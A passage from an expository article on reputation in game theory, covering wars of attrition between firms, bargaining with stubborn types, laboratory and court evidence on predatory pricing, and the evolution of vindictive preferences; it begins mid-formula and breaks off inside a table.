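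*p* = *q*ᵏ, where *k* = (1 − *b*)*a*/*b*.

In the example *k* is 1.5. As long as neither side gives in, the two reputations climb this curve together.

### A fight that can last for 95 per cent of the game

Suppose that the incumbent starts with a reputation *p* of 0.05 and the entrant with a reputation *q* of 0.1. On the curve, an incumbent's reputation of 0.05 corresponds to an entrant's reputation of 0.05 to the power 2/3, or about 0.136. The entrant's reputation is below this, so a rational entrant gives in at the very start with probability 0.29. Since 90 per cent of entrants are rational, the overall probability that the entrant gives in at once is 0.26. An entrant that comes in anyway then has a reputation of 0.1/0.74, about the required 0.136.

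From then on, a rational incumbent has an expected payoff of 0, because it is indifferent between fighting on and quitting for 0. Its expected payoff for the whole game therefore comes only from the chance that the entrant surrenders immediately, which is worth 0.26 × 30 ≈ 7.9. A rational entrant has an expected payoff of 0. If everyone had known that the entrant was rational, the incumbent would have received the full 30 without a fight. A one-in-ten chance that the entrant is vindictive reduces the incumbent's expected payoff by almost three-quarters.

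With 10 units of time left, the incumbent's reputation has doubled to 0.1 and the entrant's is 0.22. With 2 units left, the two reputations are 0.5 and 0.63, and both reach 1 when 1 unit is left. Two rational firms may therefore fight for up to 95 per cent of the game. Few fights last that long. Of those that begin, 31 per cent are still going at the halfway point and 2 per cent with a tenth of the time left. Counting the cases in which the entrant surrenders at once, two rational firms fight on average for about a quarter of the game, or the equivalent of five markets.

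The outcome depends heavily on how the two reputations compare at the start. With *p* fixed at 0.05:

| Chance that the entrant is vindictive | Side that may give in at once | Chance that it does | Rational incumbent expects | Rational entrant expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Entrant | 100% | 30 | 0 |
| 0.05 | Entrant | 63% | 18.9 | 0 |
| 0.1 | Entrant | 26% | 7.9 | 0 |
| 0.136 | Neither | – | 0 | 0 |
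| 0.2 | Incumbent | 44% | 0 | 4.4 |
| 0.5 | Incumbent | 86% | 0 | 8.6 |

When one side's reputation is much stronger than the other's, the dispute usually ends quickly. When the two reputations are equally strong, a fight is certain to start, and rational firms on both sides expect to lose as much by fighting as they gain from winning.

A longer game makes the fight longer. Kreps and Wilson point out that a game of half the length is the same game played twice as fast, so with 200 markets instead of 20, the firms could fight for 190 of them. In the one-sided game, extra markets only lengthen the peaceful stretch at the beginning.

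The danger does not always fade as vindictive types become rarer. In the example, the entrant's side gives in at once 90 per cent of the time if each side has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being vindictive, and 99 per cent of the time if the chance is one in a million. But if *b* is 0.6, *k* equals 1, and sides with equal chances of being vindictive are evenly matched, however small those chances are. If each side's chance is one in a thousand, neither gives in at once, and the fight takes up about 43 per cent of the game on average.

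Kreps and Wilson acknowledged that they looked only for an equilibrium of this form and derived it heuristically. They had not checked every detail, but were "quite sure" that it is the limit of play in ordinary rounds.

### Challengers who come only once

The entrant has a reason to fight only if it will play again. Kreps and Wilson compared this case with one in which a series of entrants each play once. The entrants are all of the same type, but the incumbent does not know which. If they are rational, the first nearly always stays out, which reveals that the rest are rational too. If it pretended to be vindictive, it would risk the losses from a fight, and only later entrants could benefit.

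A rational incumbent still has a long future, so it is quite likely to fight the first few entries. If it gave way too readily, rational entrants would have a reason to come in. But no entrant will fight hard to protect a reputation of its own. Doubt about both sides therefore leads to a war of attrition only if both also expect to gain later from looking tough now.

### Which side can afford to wait

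In the Kreps–Wilson model, the starting reputations and the payoffs determine who is likely to win, and late payoffs count as much as early ones. Schmidt (1993) studied two long-lived players who differ in patience in *Reputation and Equilibrium Characterization in Repeated Games with Conflicting Interests*. He extended Fudenberg and Levine's lower bound, proved for opponents who play only once, to games of *conflicting interests*. In such a game, the action one player would most like to commit to holds the other to its *minimax payoff*, the lowest payoff an opponent can force on it.

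The chain-store game meets this condition for both players. If the incumbent is committed to fighting, a rational entrant gets 0, which it can always get by staying out. If the entrant is committed to entering, a rational incumbent gets 0, which it can always get by accommodating.

The condition matters because a long-lived opponent may resist even when it is almost sure that resisting will lower its payoff today. If giving way leaves the opponent with its minimax payoff, fear of a worse outcome can't be its reason to resist. It will resist only if it expects a reward fairly soon, so it must think there is a real chance that the other player will back down. Each time the other player stands firm instead, that player's reputation rises, and this can happen only a limited number of times.

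Schmidt showed in the 1992 working paper that the result fails without the condition. In one example, a patient player would earn 10 per round if she could commit herself. Her opponent makes the wrong move in every twentieth round, even though he is certain that she will make the right one. He fears that breaking the pattern might provoke an unusual type that would refuse to cooperate forever. She averages only 9.5 per round, however patient she is.

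Where interests do conflict, the guarantee depends on *relative* patience. To see why with a rough calculation for the running example, suppose that an entrant treats each entry as a single test, and that one accommodation would open the market to it for good. An entrant that cares only about today enters if the chance of accommodation is above 1/2. That threshold falls to 1/11 with a discount factor of 0.9, and to 1/101 with 0.99.

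A fight after such an unpromising test raises the incumbent's reputation very little. If that reputation starts at 0.001, the incumbent may have to fight 72 entries by an entrant with a discount factor of 0.9, compared with nine by entrants who care only about the present. If the incumbent's own discount factor is 0.99, the additional fights lower its guaranteed average payoff from 1.28 per market to about 0.21. If the entrant's discount factor is also 0.99, the guarantee disappears. Schmidt's actual bound is weaker still, because he also allows for entrants that expect their reward some time after the test.

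His theorem also covers the case where each player is uncertain about the other's type. A player who is patient enough relative to the other is guaranteed nearly its commitment payoff if the other is an ordinary type. At most one player can have this advantage, and when both are equally patient, the theorem gives neither a useful guarantee.

Even a very patient incumbent may not deter all entry if the entrants have other sources of information. Dilmé and Kolb found that, in their game with outside news, the news wears down any reputation a rational incumbent builds, so entry can continue even over a very long series of markets.

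### Bargainers who may be stubborn

*Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) studies two people who are dividing a sum of money and can choose how much to demand, whereas an entrant in the chain-store game can only enter or stay out. Each bargainer may be a stubborn type that always demands a fixed share and accepts nothing less. A rational bargainer can imitate a stubborn one or concede.

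Take the simplest case, with one stubborn demand on each side. Bargainer 1 demands the share α₁ and bargainer 2 the share α₂, and together they ask for more than there is. Let *z*ᵢ be the probability that bargainer *i* is stubborn and *r*ᵢ the rate at which *i* discounts the future. If bargainer 2 concedes, she gets 1 − α₁ now. By waiting she loses interest on that amount, but she gains α₁ + α₂ − 1 if bargainer 1 concedes first. To keep her indifferent, bargainer 1's side must concede at the rate

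λ₁ = *r*₂(1 − α₁) / (α₁ + α₂ − 1),

and λ₂ follows in the same way. If bargainer *i* did not concede at the start, everyone would be sure that *i* was stubborn after a time

*T*ᵢ = −ln *z*ᵢ / λᵢ.

The bargainer with the larger *T* is weaker and must concede immediately with some probability, so that both reputations reach 1 at the same time. Neither bargainer concedes after the smaller *T*.

Suppose that two bargainers each demand 60 per cent of a sum of money, discount at 1 per cent a week, and are stubborn with probability 0.01. Each side has a 2 per cent chance of conceding per week, and the standoff can last 230 weeks, though the average is about 25. Each rational bargainer expects only 40 per cent of the money, so a fifth of its value is lost to delay. Making stubbornness equally rarer on both sides does not reduce this loss. If bargainer 2 is instead stubborn with probability 0.04,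 bargainer 1 concedes immediately with probability 0.75.

Making a bigger demand also weakens a bargainer. If each side is again stubborn with probability 0.01, but bargainer 1 now demands 80 per cent, her *T* is twice her opponent's and she has to concede at once with probability 0.9. If the probability of stubbornness falls to 0.0001 on each side, her probability of conceding at once rises to 0.99.

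Abreu and Gul show that if each side can imitate many different stubborn types, including moderate ones, delay vanishes as stubbornness becomes rare. Each bargainer can secure close to a particular share by asking for slightly less than it, because an opponent who demands too much then becomes the weaker side. These shares are inversely proportional to the bargainers' discount rates, so someone who discounts at 1 per cent a week gets two-thirds against someone who discounts at 2 per cent. Neither firm in the chain-store game can protect itself with such a moderate demand.

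Abreu and Gul also proved two results that Kreps and Wilson had left open or not considered. The equilibrium is unique when there is one stubborn type on each side, and the outcome does not depend on the order or timing of offers when offers are frequent. Doubt on both sides is again essential, because if one bargainer is known to be rational and the other may be stubborn, they agree almost immediately. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, found that laboratory subjects do imitate stubborn types.

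### One reputation on two fronts

The chain store profited because every market could see how it behaved in the others. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser (2026), in *Reputational Spillovers*, showed that this visibility can hurt a player whose opponents also have reputations. In their model, a central player is in two public disputes at once, under Abreu and Gul's rules, and is either stubborn in both or in neither.

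For example, a firm might be bargaining with a large union and a small one. The dispute with the large union is worth 3, the dispute with the small union is worth 1, and whoever holds out longer in a dispute gets 60 per cent of its value. The chance of being stubborn is 8 per cent for the large union, 4 per cent for the firm and 2 per cent for the small union. If the two disputes were private, the firm would give in to the large union at once half the time, and the small union would give in to the firm at once half the time. The firm would expect to get 1.7 in total from the two disputes.

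When both disputes are public, the firm gives in to both unions at once with probability 0.29, and the small union never gives in at the start. The firm's expected payoff falls to 1.6 and the large union does worse than it would in private, while the small union's expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.46.

If the firm concedes to either union, it shows that it is flexible and then has to concede to the other as well. The large union waits at first because it has the best reputation of the three. Holding out delays the settlement of both disputes, but only the small union might concede in the meantime. The firm is therefore willing to hold out only if the small union concedes at a higher rate than it would in a private dispute. In this example, the rate is four times as high.

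Because of this high rate, a small union that keeps fighting gains reputation quickly. The firm's reputation would lag behind, so the firm has to sometimes concede at the start to make up the difference.

If the firm starts with the best reputation of the three, public and private disputes have the same outcome. But if one union has the best reputation and the firm has the second best, the firm's loss persists even as each party's probability of being stubborn shrinks towards zero, with the ratios between the three probabilities fixed.

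### Higher stakes, better information and precedents

Rational opponents can also fight without any real fear of vindictive types, because neither knows how much the other wants to win. In *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation*, Sorokin and Winter (2026) model two parties in a confrontation that may end in disaster at any moment. The party that concedes gets a safe payoff of 1, and the other gets 1 plus its own benefit from winning. If disaster happens first, both get 0. They add a small chance that a party never concedes, but only to select one of the game's many equilibria, and then let that chance shrink to zero.

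If each party's expected benefit is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the formulas give an 87 per cent chance that one party concedes before disaster. Doubling the range, to between 0 and 2, lowers the chance to 79 per cent, because parties with more to gain hold out longer.

Better knowledge of one's own stakes has the opposite effect. Suppose the average benefit is 0.5, but the parties know their own benefits only vaguely, so their estimates all lie between 0.25 and 0.75. The chance of a peaceful end is then about 84 per cent. Sharper information spreads the estimates over the whole range from 0 to 1 and raises the chance back to 87 per cent. Some parties learn that they have little to gain and concede earlier, while others learn that they have a lot to gain and hold out longer. The early concessions matter more because one is enough to end the confrontation.

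*Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei, 2025) presents a model in which nobody has a hidden type. Two players divide a new sum in every period, can openly bind themselves to a demand at a small cost, and lose that period's money if their demands clash. When neither binds itself, they repeat the last division they reached, so a player that accepts a bad deal also sets a bad precedent. If the players are patient and the cost of binding is low, there are equilibria in which both demand exactly half in almost every period, and conflict is rare despite the incentive to fight over precedents.

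## Evidence from laboratories, markets and civil wars

Several predictions of the Kreps–Wilson equilibrium can be tested. Entrants should stay out until near the end, a rational incumbent should fight early and accommodate more often later, and once the incumbent accommodates, every later entrant should enter. In the running example, raising the prior from 0.1 to 0.3 should delay the first entry from market 3 to market 1.

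Common sense would predict most of this for anyone with a reputation to protect, so finding it in practice is only weak evidence for the mathematics. Changing the payoffs gives a harder test. Near the end of the game, each side randomises just enough to keep the other indifferent, so each side's odds depend on the other side's payoffs. Suppose the incumbent's gain from an unchallenged market doubles from 1.5 to 3. In equilibrium, a rational incumbent still fights entrant 3 with probability 1/3, but an indifferent entrant now stays out with probability 1/3 instead of 2/3. Without the theory, most people would probably guess that an incumbent with more to protect fights harder and that entrants stay out more often.

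### The doubts that subjects bring with them

Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, used a lending game with the same structure. In each of eight rounds, a lender decides whether to make a loan, and the borrower then repays or keeps the money. Most borrowers earn more in a single round by keeping the money, but the experimenters gave a few of them payoffs that made repaying the better choice. Repaying corresponds to fighting because it costs an ordinary borrower money now but encourages lenders later. In equilibrium, ordinary borrowers repay in the early rounds and default increasingly often as the end approaches.

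After subjects had played the eight-round game many times, their behaviour roughly followed this pattern, but borrowers repaid more often, and until later in the game, than the theory predicted. Camerer and Weigelt found that this would be rational if lenders believed there was an extra 0.17 probability, beyond the one set in the experiment, that a borrower simply preferred to repay. They called this extra probability a *homemade prior*.

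The idea is plausible, because an experimenter controls what subjects earn but not what they think of one another. The effect could also be large. In the running example, adding a homemade prior of 0.17 to the planted 0.1 would also deter entrant 2, leaving only the last market exposed. Without any planted types, the 0.17 alone would deter the first 18 entrants. On this view, Selten's paradox would rarely arise among real people, because they never fully believe that others have the payoffs stated in the instructions.

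The weakness is that Camerer and Weigelt inferred the 0.17 from the same behaviour it was meant to explain. If it measures something real, a similar figure should fit other experiments. Neral and Ochs (1992) tested this in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, using a version of the same game. With the original payoffs, they got much the same results. When they changed the borrowers' payoffs, behaviour shifted systematically in the opposite direction to the theory's prediction. No homemade prior of the kind Camerer and Weigelt proposed could account for the shift, and the earlier estimate did not fit the new data either.

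This counts against the equilibrium much more than against the general idea of reputation. The prediction that failed was specific to the theory, and subjects still behaved better early than late when others were unsure about them.

### The chain-store game with real players

In *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994) tested entry deterrence directly. One subject played a monopolist who met a different entrant in each of eight periods. "Weak" monopolists earned more in any single period by accommodating the entrant, while "strong" ones always did better by fighting.

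In experiments by Jung and colleagues, weak monopolists often fought every early entrant, whether or not the experimenters had planted strong monopolists among them. If everyone had taken the payoffs at face value when there were no strong monopolists, Selten's induction would have applied and nobody would have fought. So the subjects either had their own doubts about the payoffs or did not reason back from the last period. The experimenters nevertheless rejected several of the Kreps–Wilson predictions, and also found important departures from more general sequential equilibrium models.

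Experiments closer to Selten's original game, with no planted types, have given mixed results. In one set of three experiments, entrants came in on 459 of 550 occasions, and stores that tried to deter them mostly failed. In another experiment, 96 subjects ran a store through 20 rounds. In the version where an unchallenged town paid 5, stores averaged a total of about 47, much closer to the 40 that backward induction predicts than to the 91 that Selten's deterrence theory predicts. Only eight of the 96 subjects accommodated every time, and none fought every time.

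Tingley and Walter (2011), in *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building*, tested whether a reputation is more valuable when a defender faces more entrants in sequence, as Milgrom and Roberts had argued. Brandts and Figueras (2003), in *An exploration of reputation formation in experimental games*, had taken a similar approach. Tingley and Walter used the payoffs of Jung and colleagues. A defender got 300 points if nobody challenged it and 160 if it gave way to a challenge, and a weak defender got 70 if it fought. Compared with giving way, a weak defender therefore lost 90 points by fighting and gained 140 by deterring an entrant, which makes *a* about 1.56 in the units of the running example.

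The entrants knew that one defender in three was strong. Some sessions had four entrants and others had eight. Each defender faced the full sequence of entrants four times, so players had a chance to learn.

With eight entrants, the theory predicts that the first three stay out and that weak defenders would certainly fight them if they came in. After that, about 36 per cent of entrants should come in as long as the defender has never given way, because the payoffs require an indifferent entrant to stay out with probability 90/140, or about 64 per cent. With only four entrants, 36 per cent should come in from the start, and weak defenders should sometimes give way to the first.

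More than 80 per cent of first entrants came in when the game had four entrants, and the rate with eight was statistically indistinguishable. Most weak defenders gave way to the first entrant in both versions. Weak defenders facing eight entrants actually fought the first one significantly less often than those facing four, by 24 percentage points. From the third entrant on, however, subjects who faced a defender that had never given way tended to stay out, even in the short game.

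In the laboratory, the first entrant was the least afraid of a fight, although in the equilibrium it has the most to fear and an early fight would teach later entrants nothing. Entrants seem to have waited to see what a defender would do and kept away from those that fought. Most people imagine reputation working this way, but it costs the incumbent more, because it has to fight a few early entrants, whereas the Kreps–Wilson incumbent may never have to fight at all.

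The early entrants responded reasonably to how people actually played, since so many weak defenders gave way to them.

### Why weak defenders fought

Tingley and Walter tested whether defenders fought to build a reputation or simply because they liked fighting. They ran a version of the game with only one entrant, where a reputation would have no later use, and weak defenders chose to fight only 8 per cent of the time. Most of the fighting in the longer games must therefore have been meant to deter later entrants. One subject advised weak players to fight the first three entrants and accommodate the fourth, because by then "no one's going to see the results of your action".

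That subject had reasoned back one step and stopped. Many others did much the same. Weak defenders who had not yet given way kept fighting until the next-to-last entrant, well after the theory predicts they would waver. Jung and colleagues had found a milder version, in which half of their inexperienced weak monopolists still fought at that point. Subjects had little chance to discover the mistake, because fighting once too often near the end lowers their payoff only slightly.

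Experience helped more at the start of the row. Weak defenders learned to fight the first entrant more often, but after four runs about half of them still gave way. Many played consistently. Some accommodated every time and explained afterwards that 160 points is more than 70, which is true of any single round but is the wrong comparison for the whole row. Others fought nearly every time. Averaging the two groups makes defenders appear to randomise, even if few individuals do.

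Entrants also had motives that the model leaves out. An entrant who stayed out got 95 points while the defender got 300, and some entrants complained that the game favoured defenders. Challenging the defender made their payoffs more equal, whether or not the defender fought.

Tingley and Walter's method might also make fighting look easier than it is. They asked defenders to say in advance what they would do if the entrant came in, so the experiment recorded a choice even when the entrant stayed out. Defenders therefore never had to choose while facing an actual entrant, when they would rather accommodate. Trockel's rewriting of the game also removed this moment. In a follow-up with a single round, though, subjects behaved almost identically whether they chose in advance or after seeing the entrant's move.

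Chong, Camerer and Ho (2006) built such differences between people into a formal model in *A learning-based model of repeated games with incomplete information*. In the model, some short-run players learn from what they have seen instead of working out an equilibrium. Some long-run players think only about the current round, while others understand how the learners adjust and "teach" them, for instance by fighting early so that the learners stop entering. This fits the pattern in Tingley and Walter's data, where the first entrant comes in and the later ones learn to stay out.

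An earlier report of the work, *Strategic Teaching and Equilibrium Models of Repeated Trust and Entry Games* (2002), addressed the main complaint about homemade priors. The researchers first ran one-shot games to measure what share of people act honestly or aggressively when there are no later rounds to consider, so they could use that measured share in the model instead of choosing a number that fitted. Across 28 sessions and 25,000 observations, the teaching model fitted modestly better than a rival in which players choose better options more often but make mistakes, which is weak grounds for preferring its account of how the subjects were thinking.

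Bargaining experiments support the broad idea too. Embrey and colleagues had subjects divide money under Abreu and Gul's rules, with planted types who would not move from a fixed demand. Ordinary subjects copied the planted demands, as the theory predicts, and the results agreed qualitatively with the model. The planted types gave subjects something definite to imitate, whereas bargainers outside a laboratory have to guess which kinds of stubbornness their opponents would find believable.

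An entry game in which incumbents fight by choosing a single option is also very different from a price war. Bruttel and Glöckner (2017) thought that the very simple choices in Jung and colleagues' design limited what researchers could learn from it about real markets. Experiments with more realistic pricing had mixed results, and in a classroom version by Monica Capra and colleagues, incumbents only sometimes reached a monopoly position. Bruttel and Glöckner concluded that researchers still lacked a design that reliably produced predatory pricing. The laboratory evidence is therefore strongest for a game in which the experimenter has made toughness a single, obvious move.

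### Fighting ships and other price wars

Many firms have taken losses to hurt a rival. *Predatory Pricing*, by Bolton, Brodley and Riordan, collects some of the best-known cases. Nineteenth-century shipping lines formed cartels called conferences, which agreed on rates and sent "fighting ships" to undercut outsiders. When the Mogul Steamship Company tried to enter the China trade, the conference quoted rates so low that, in the words of the judge Lord Esher, "they themselves could not carry on the trade" had the rates continued. It also sent empty ships to Hankow to underbid the newcomer for cargo. The economist Fiona Scott Morton later searched the archives on British shipping cartels between 1879 and 1929 and described the same practice.

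Match monopolists in Canada and the United Kingdom used a cheaper method. They launched a low-priced brand only in a new competitor's local area, and withdrew it once the competitor left or sold out. In the American cement industry, producers punished a firm that ignored the cartel's prices by drastically cutting the price at that firm's location. A leading Canadian supermarket chain built new stores beside an entrant's, apparently only to make the entrant lose money, although the new stores lost money too.

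These cases refute the claim that no sensible firm would ever do such a thing. They are weaker evidence for the chain-store model, in which a firm fights one rival to frighten others, because a firm may also fight to get rid of the rival it currently faces. Bolton and colleagues describe several ways this can work. Banks that see a small firm's profits fall may stop lending to it because they can't tell a price war from bad management. Secret discounts in a town where a rival is testing a product can convince the rival that demand is weak. A deep price cut can persuade a rival that the incumbent's costs are lower than they are. In all of these situations, a researcher would see low prices followed by an exit, just as in a fight for reputation.

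The details of a case sometimes help to distinguish the motives. Bolton and colleagues think the supermarket case supports the reputation account. The American Tobacco Company secretly controlled firms that posed as independents and sold at low prices in its rivals' territory until the rivals sold their businesses cheaply. A company that hides its part in a price war gains no reputation for toughness from it, although it may well convince a rival that the market has become unprofitable. Bolton and colleagues therefore discuss this case as an example of false signals about costs.

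Even the basic facts can be in dispute. Bolton and colleagues count the American Sugar Trust as a predator for pricing below cost against new entrants between 1887 and 1914. In studies from 1969, Eichner saw those price wars as predation, while Zerbe saw them as ordinary competition in response to entry.

### How often does it happen?

Counts of predatory pricing cases differ widely. In his 1969 dissertation, *The Myth of Predatory Pricing*, Roland Koller examined 23 court cases with informative records and found attempted predation in seven and successful predation in four. Richard Zerbe and Donald Cooper later examined 40 cases from 1940 to 1982 and found predatory pricing in 27.

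Neither figure measures how common predation is, because both are drawn from court cases. Bolton and colleagues point out that strong cases often settle, a rival that gives in to the threat has no reason to sue, and one that sells out to the predator may sign away its claims. The law also affects the sample. For most of Koller's period, American courts treated sustained local price-cutting by a large firm as almost automatically illegal, so lawyers would have warned their clients against it. Predation succeeded in two of the six cases that predate the strict law of 1936 and in two of the 17 that followed it, but with numbers this small the difference could easily be chance.

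Missing lawsuits are only part of the difficulty in testing the reputation model. In the running example, a rational incumbent usually never has to fight. It would earn monopoly profits by scaring off potential entrants, so there would be no price war to record, let alone take to court.

The economist John Lott raised a different doubt. He argued that managers who decide on a price war are paid according to short-run profits, so they would bear the cost of a fight and might never see the benefit. This doubt is worth raising about any theory that treats a firm as one patient person. Bolton and colleagues reply that Lott misread how firms pay their managers and that his statistics do not support his conclusion.

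### What the courts made of the theory

American courts took their view of predation from an older generation of economists. In 1958 John McGee went through the trial record of Standard Oil, the classic predator, and found little sign that it had priced below cost to drive out its rivals. He also argued that the strategy makes no sense, because the large firm has to cut prices on far more sales than its small rival, and the rival can borrow to survive. Giocoli (2022) notes in *The Chicago School and the Irrelevance of Predation* that Chicago economists continued to dismiss predation as unprofitable, both in itself and compared with other strategies.

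McGee's argument resembles Selten's induction in assuming that everyone knows everyone else's position. Holt and Scheffman (1988), in *Strategic Business Behavior and Antitrust*, point out that if the predator really has the advantage and the victim knows all the relevant facts, it is unclear why the victim was ever in the market.

The Supreme Court nevertheless adopted the sceptics' view. In *Matsushita* (1986) it cited a consensus that predatory pricing schemes are "rarely tried, and even more rarely successful", and it repeated the view in *Brooke Group* (1993). A plaintiff must now show that the price was below some measure of cost and that the predator could expect to recoup its losses. No plaintiff won a predatory pricing case on the merits in federal court between *Brooke Group* and the article by Bolton and colleagues several years later.

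Both requirements fit the chain-store model badly. In the model, an incumbent that fights earns less than it would by accommodating the entrant, but its price can easily still cover its costs. An incumbent that fights entrant 20 loses 1 in that market and protects up to 24 in others. A court that looked for recoupment only in the market where the price war took place would find a firm acting against its own interest, and might conclude that the price war was not predatory.

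Phillip Areeda and Donald Turner proposed the original cost test in 1975. Under their rule, a dominant firm is safe if its price covers its average variable cost. Comanor and Frech want courts to treat the comparison as useful but not decisive. Bolton and colleagues would keep a cost test but let plaintiffs prove predation by identifying a coherent strategy and showing that the firm followed it. They would also let the firm argue that its low prices brought efficiency gains. Courts have reason to be careful, because a low price is usually what competition is supposed to produce, and a firm that fears a lawsuit may keep its prices high.

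*Hunting Unicorns* (Edlin, Roux and colleagues, 2019) tested rules against predatory pricing in the laboratory, with a monopolist and one potential entrant. With no rule, the threat of price cuts after entry kept entrants out and let monopolists charge monopoly prices. The *Brooke Group* standard did not help, because it prohibits only prices below cost and these price cuts were above cost. William Baumol's 1979 proposal lowered prices after a rival's exit, and Aaron Edlin's 2002 proposal lowered prices before entry and encouraged entry. Under both proposals, however, competition after entry was weaker than with no rule. These monopolists could threaten a price cut that was still profitable, so they may not have needed to bluff. But the experiment does measure how often entrants stayed away, which court records can't show.

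Outside the United States, a few authorities have gone further. CPI Antitrust Chronicle's *Predatory Pricing* (2022) discusses predation as a way of using power in one market to gain an advantage in another, which is closer to the logic of the chain store. It identifies only two examples, the Napp case in the United Kingdom and the Qualcomm case in the European Union, and suggests that authorities may be missing others. In an early case, India's Competition Commission condemned a financially powerful firm for charging nothing, and it has since substantially modernised its approach.

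### Separatists and other challengers

Governments face a similar problem when several regions or peoples might one day demand independence. A concession to one group may encourage the rest, so a government might fight to keep a territory even if losing it would do less harm than the war. Political scientists use the term *reputation for resolve*, which Tingley and Walter define as others' belief that a player who fought a past challenger will fight again in a sufficiently similar situation.

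Barbara Walter found in 2009 that governments with a reputation for toughness could deter later separatists. Studies of states in general by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing (1977), Jonathan Mercer (1996) and Daryl Press (2005) found instead that reputations did not appear to influence how state leaders behaved, even when leaders believed that they would.

If that is right, the equilibrium is odd, because leaders would be fighting to impress an audience that isn't paying attention, and a rational leader should stop once he finds out. But leaders may never find out. A leader who fights and then meets no challenge will probably credit the fight, even if nobody had been planning to challenge him.

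The two sets of findings may also concern different situations. Separatists inside one country face the same government over the same kind of demand, much as Selten's competitors face the same store. Two international crises may differ in the territory at stake, the military balance and the allies involved, so a retreat in one may be a poor guide to behavior in the next. Tingley and Walter's qualification about similar situations may therefore explain much of the difference between the findings.

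They suggest another explanation, based on their experiment. Most first entrants came in, and most weak defenders gave way to them. A researcher who studied the early part of such a series would find that reputation hardly mattered, while one who studied the later part would find that it mattered a good deal, and historians usually don't know which part they are studying.

Better comparisons are hard to find, because testing the effect of repetition alone would require two states that differ only in the number of challengers they face. Tingley and Walter imagine comparing China, with four potential aggressors, to India, with eight, but point out that the two countries differ in far too many other ways. A state's type can also change, since a government that has fought several wars may no longer be willing or able to fight another. Tingley and Walter also caution that students building reputations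 in a laboratory does not prove that state leaders will do the same.

### The challenges that never happen

Successful deterrence leaves no event to study, which is a problem for all the field evidence. The running example shows how misleading the remaining events can be. Suppose a researcher studies many incumbents, each with 20 markets and a prior of 0.1, and records how they respond to every entry. In equilibrium, there are about 2.7 entries per incumbent, all in the last three markets, and the incumbents fight only one in five of them. The researcher would reasonably report that incumbents nearly always back down and that threats to fight are mostly empty, even though fear of a fight kept entrants out of the first 17 markets.

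Studies of international crises risk missing the cases where a reputation for toughness deterred a challenge, because a crisis begins with a challenge that deterrence failed to prevent. The same applies to samples of price wars and lawsuits.

The challengers who do appear are also unusual. In Milgrom and Roberts's model, the entrants who challenge a feared incumbent are those with the worst alternatives, some of whom would enter even if they were certain of a fight. A government with a fearsome record would then face mainly desperate rebels, and its wars might be longer and bloodier than those of a government that everyone thinks is soft. A researcher comparing the two could easily conclude that toughness provokes resistance. To find out whether toughness deters rebellion, the researcher has to count the groups that could have rebelled but did not, and has to identify them without a rebellion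 as evidence.

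## Reputation compared with the evolution of vindictive preferences

The reputation models assume a prior, δ, without explaining where it comes from. In the running example, a rational incumbent earns 25.5 only because entrants think that one incumbent in ten is vindictive. Entrants who deal with many incumbents should eventually learn the true share, so if vindictive incumbents did badly and disappeared, entrants should stop fearing them.

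The survival of vindictive incumbents is easy to explain if they fight because they lose little by it. Suppose a vindictive incumbent lost nothing by fighting. In the equilibrium where the prior probability of a vindictive type is 0.1, it would earn about 26.8 over the 20 markets, more than the rational type, so firms like it should become more common.

The puzzle concerns incumbents that fight because they enjoy it. When they fight, their *material payoff* (what they gain in resources or offspring, not counting enjoyment) is −1, the same as anyone else's.

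### How a costly taste could spread

In 1992 Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari proposed what economists now call the *indirect evolutionary approach*. In most evolutionary game theory, each player always makes the same move, and evolution determines which moves spread. In the indirect approach, players choose whatever best suits their preferences. Their choices determine their material payoffs, and the preferences of those who earn the most become more common.

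In *What to maximize if you must*, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) mention that preferences can spread through upbringing and imitation of successful people as well as through inheritance. They add that successful types may take part in a larger share of dealings, which seems to describe firms well.

The evolutionary approach tests any supposed taste by whether people who have it do at least as well materially as people who don't. Güth (1995), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives*, applied this test to people who retaliate when it is too late to prevent any harm. He argued that a readiness to retaliate can still bring greater reproductive success.

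### One incumbent, one entrant, one meeting

The simplest case is a single market from the running example, with *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 0.5. An incumbent and an entrant meet only once, so neither can build a reputation.

If entrants can see an incumbent's type, they stay out of markets with vindictive incumbents and enter against rational ones. A vindictive incumbent earns 1.5 and a rational one earns 0. Because the vindictive incumbent never has to fight, its vindictiveness doesn't lower its payoff, and the trait spreads.

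If an incumbent's type is hidden, entrants can base their decisions only on the share of vindictive incumbents in the population. When that share is below one half, they enter every market. A vindictive incumbent then fights and gets −1, while a rational one accommodates and gets 0, so vindictiveness dies out.

When more than half of incumbents are vindictive, all entrants stay out and both types of incumbent earn 1.5. But occasionally someone will enter by accident, and each accident lowers a vindictive incumbent's payoff by 1 more than a rational one's. The vindictive share therefore drifts down to one half, and once it drops below that, everyone enters.

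General results are consistent with this. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) found that when players meet at random and can't see one another's preferences, evolution favours those who simply maximise their material payoffs. But Heifetz and colleagues proved that when preferences are visible, some amount of distortion in a player's objective usually raises that player's material payoff, so evolution does not remove it. This holds in almost every game of the kind they study and for almost every way of distorting the objective.

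An example illustrates their reasoning. Two firms sell the same product at a price of 30 minus their total output, and production is free. If both maximise profit, each sells 10 units at a price of 10 and earns 100. Now suppose one firm's owner likes selling and values each unit sold at 3 more than the money it brings in. If the rival knows this, the eager firm sells 12 units and the rival cuts back to 9. The price is then 9, and the eager firm earns 108.

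If the rival doesn't know and keeps selling 10 units, the eager firm sells 11.5 at a price of 8.5 and makes 97.75. So the taste directly costs the firm 2.25, but when the rival can see it, the rival's response adds 10.25. The direct cost is small because a firm near its best output loses little by missing it slightly, but that reasoning doesn't limit the gain from the rival's response.

The theorem does not apply directly to entry deterrence because it relies on small adjustments to choices such as output, whereas Selten's chain store can only fight or accommodate. A slight taste for fighting wouldn't change what the store does, so it wouldn't deter entrants.

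### When entrants can partly tell

People usually have some idea of a stranger's temper without being sure of it. Suppose each incumbent seems either tough or soft, and this impression is right nine times in ten. Entrants combine it with what they know about the population.

| Share of vindictive incumbents | What entrants do | Vindictive incumbent earns | Rational incumbent earns |
|---|---|---|---|
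| Below 10% | Enter every market | −1 | 0 |
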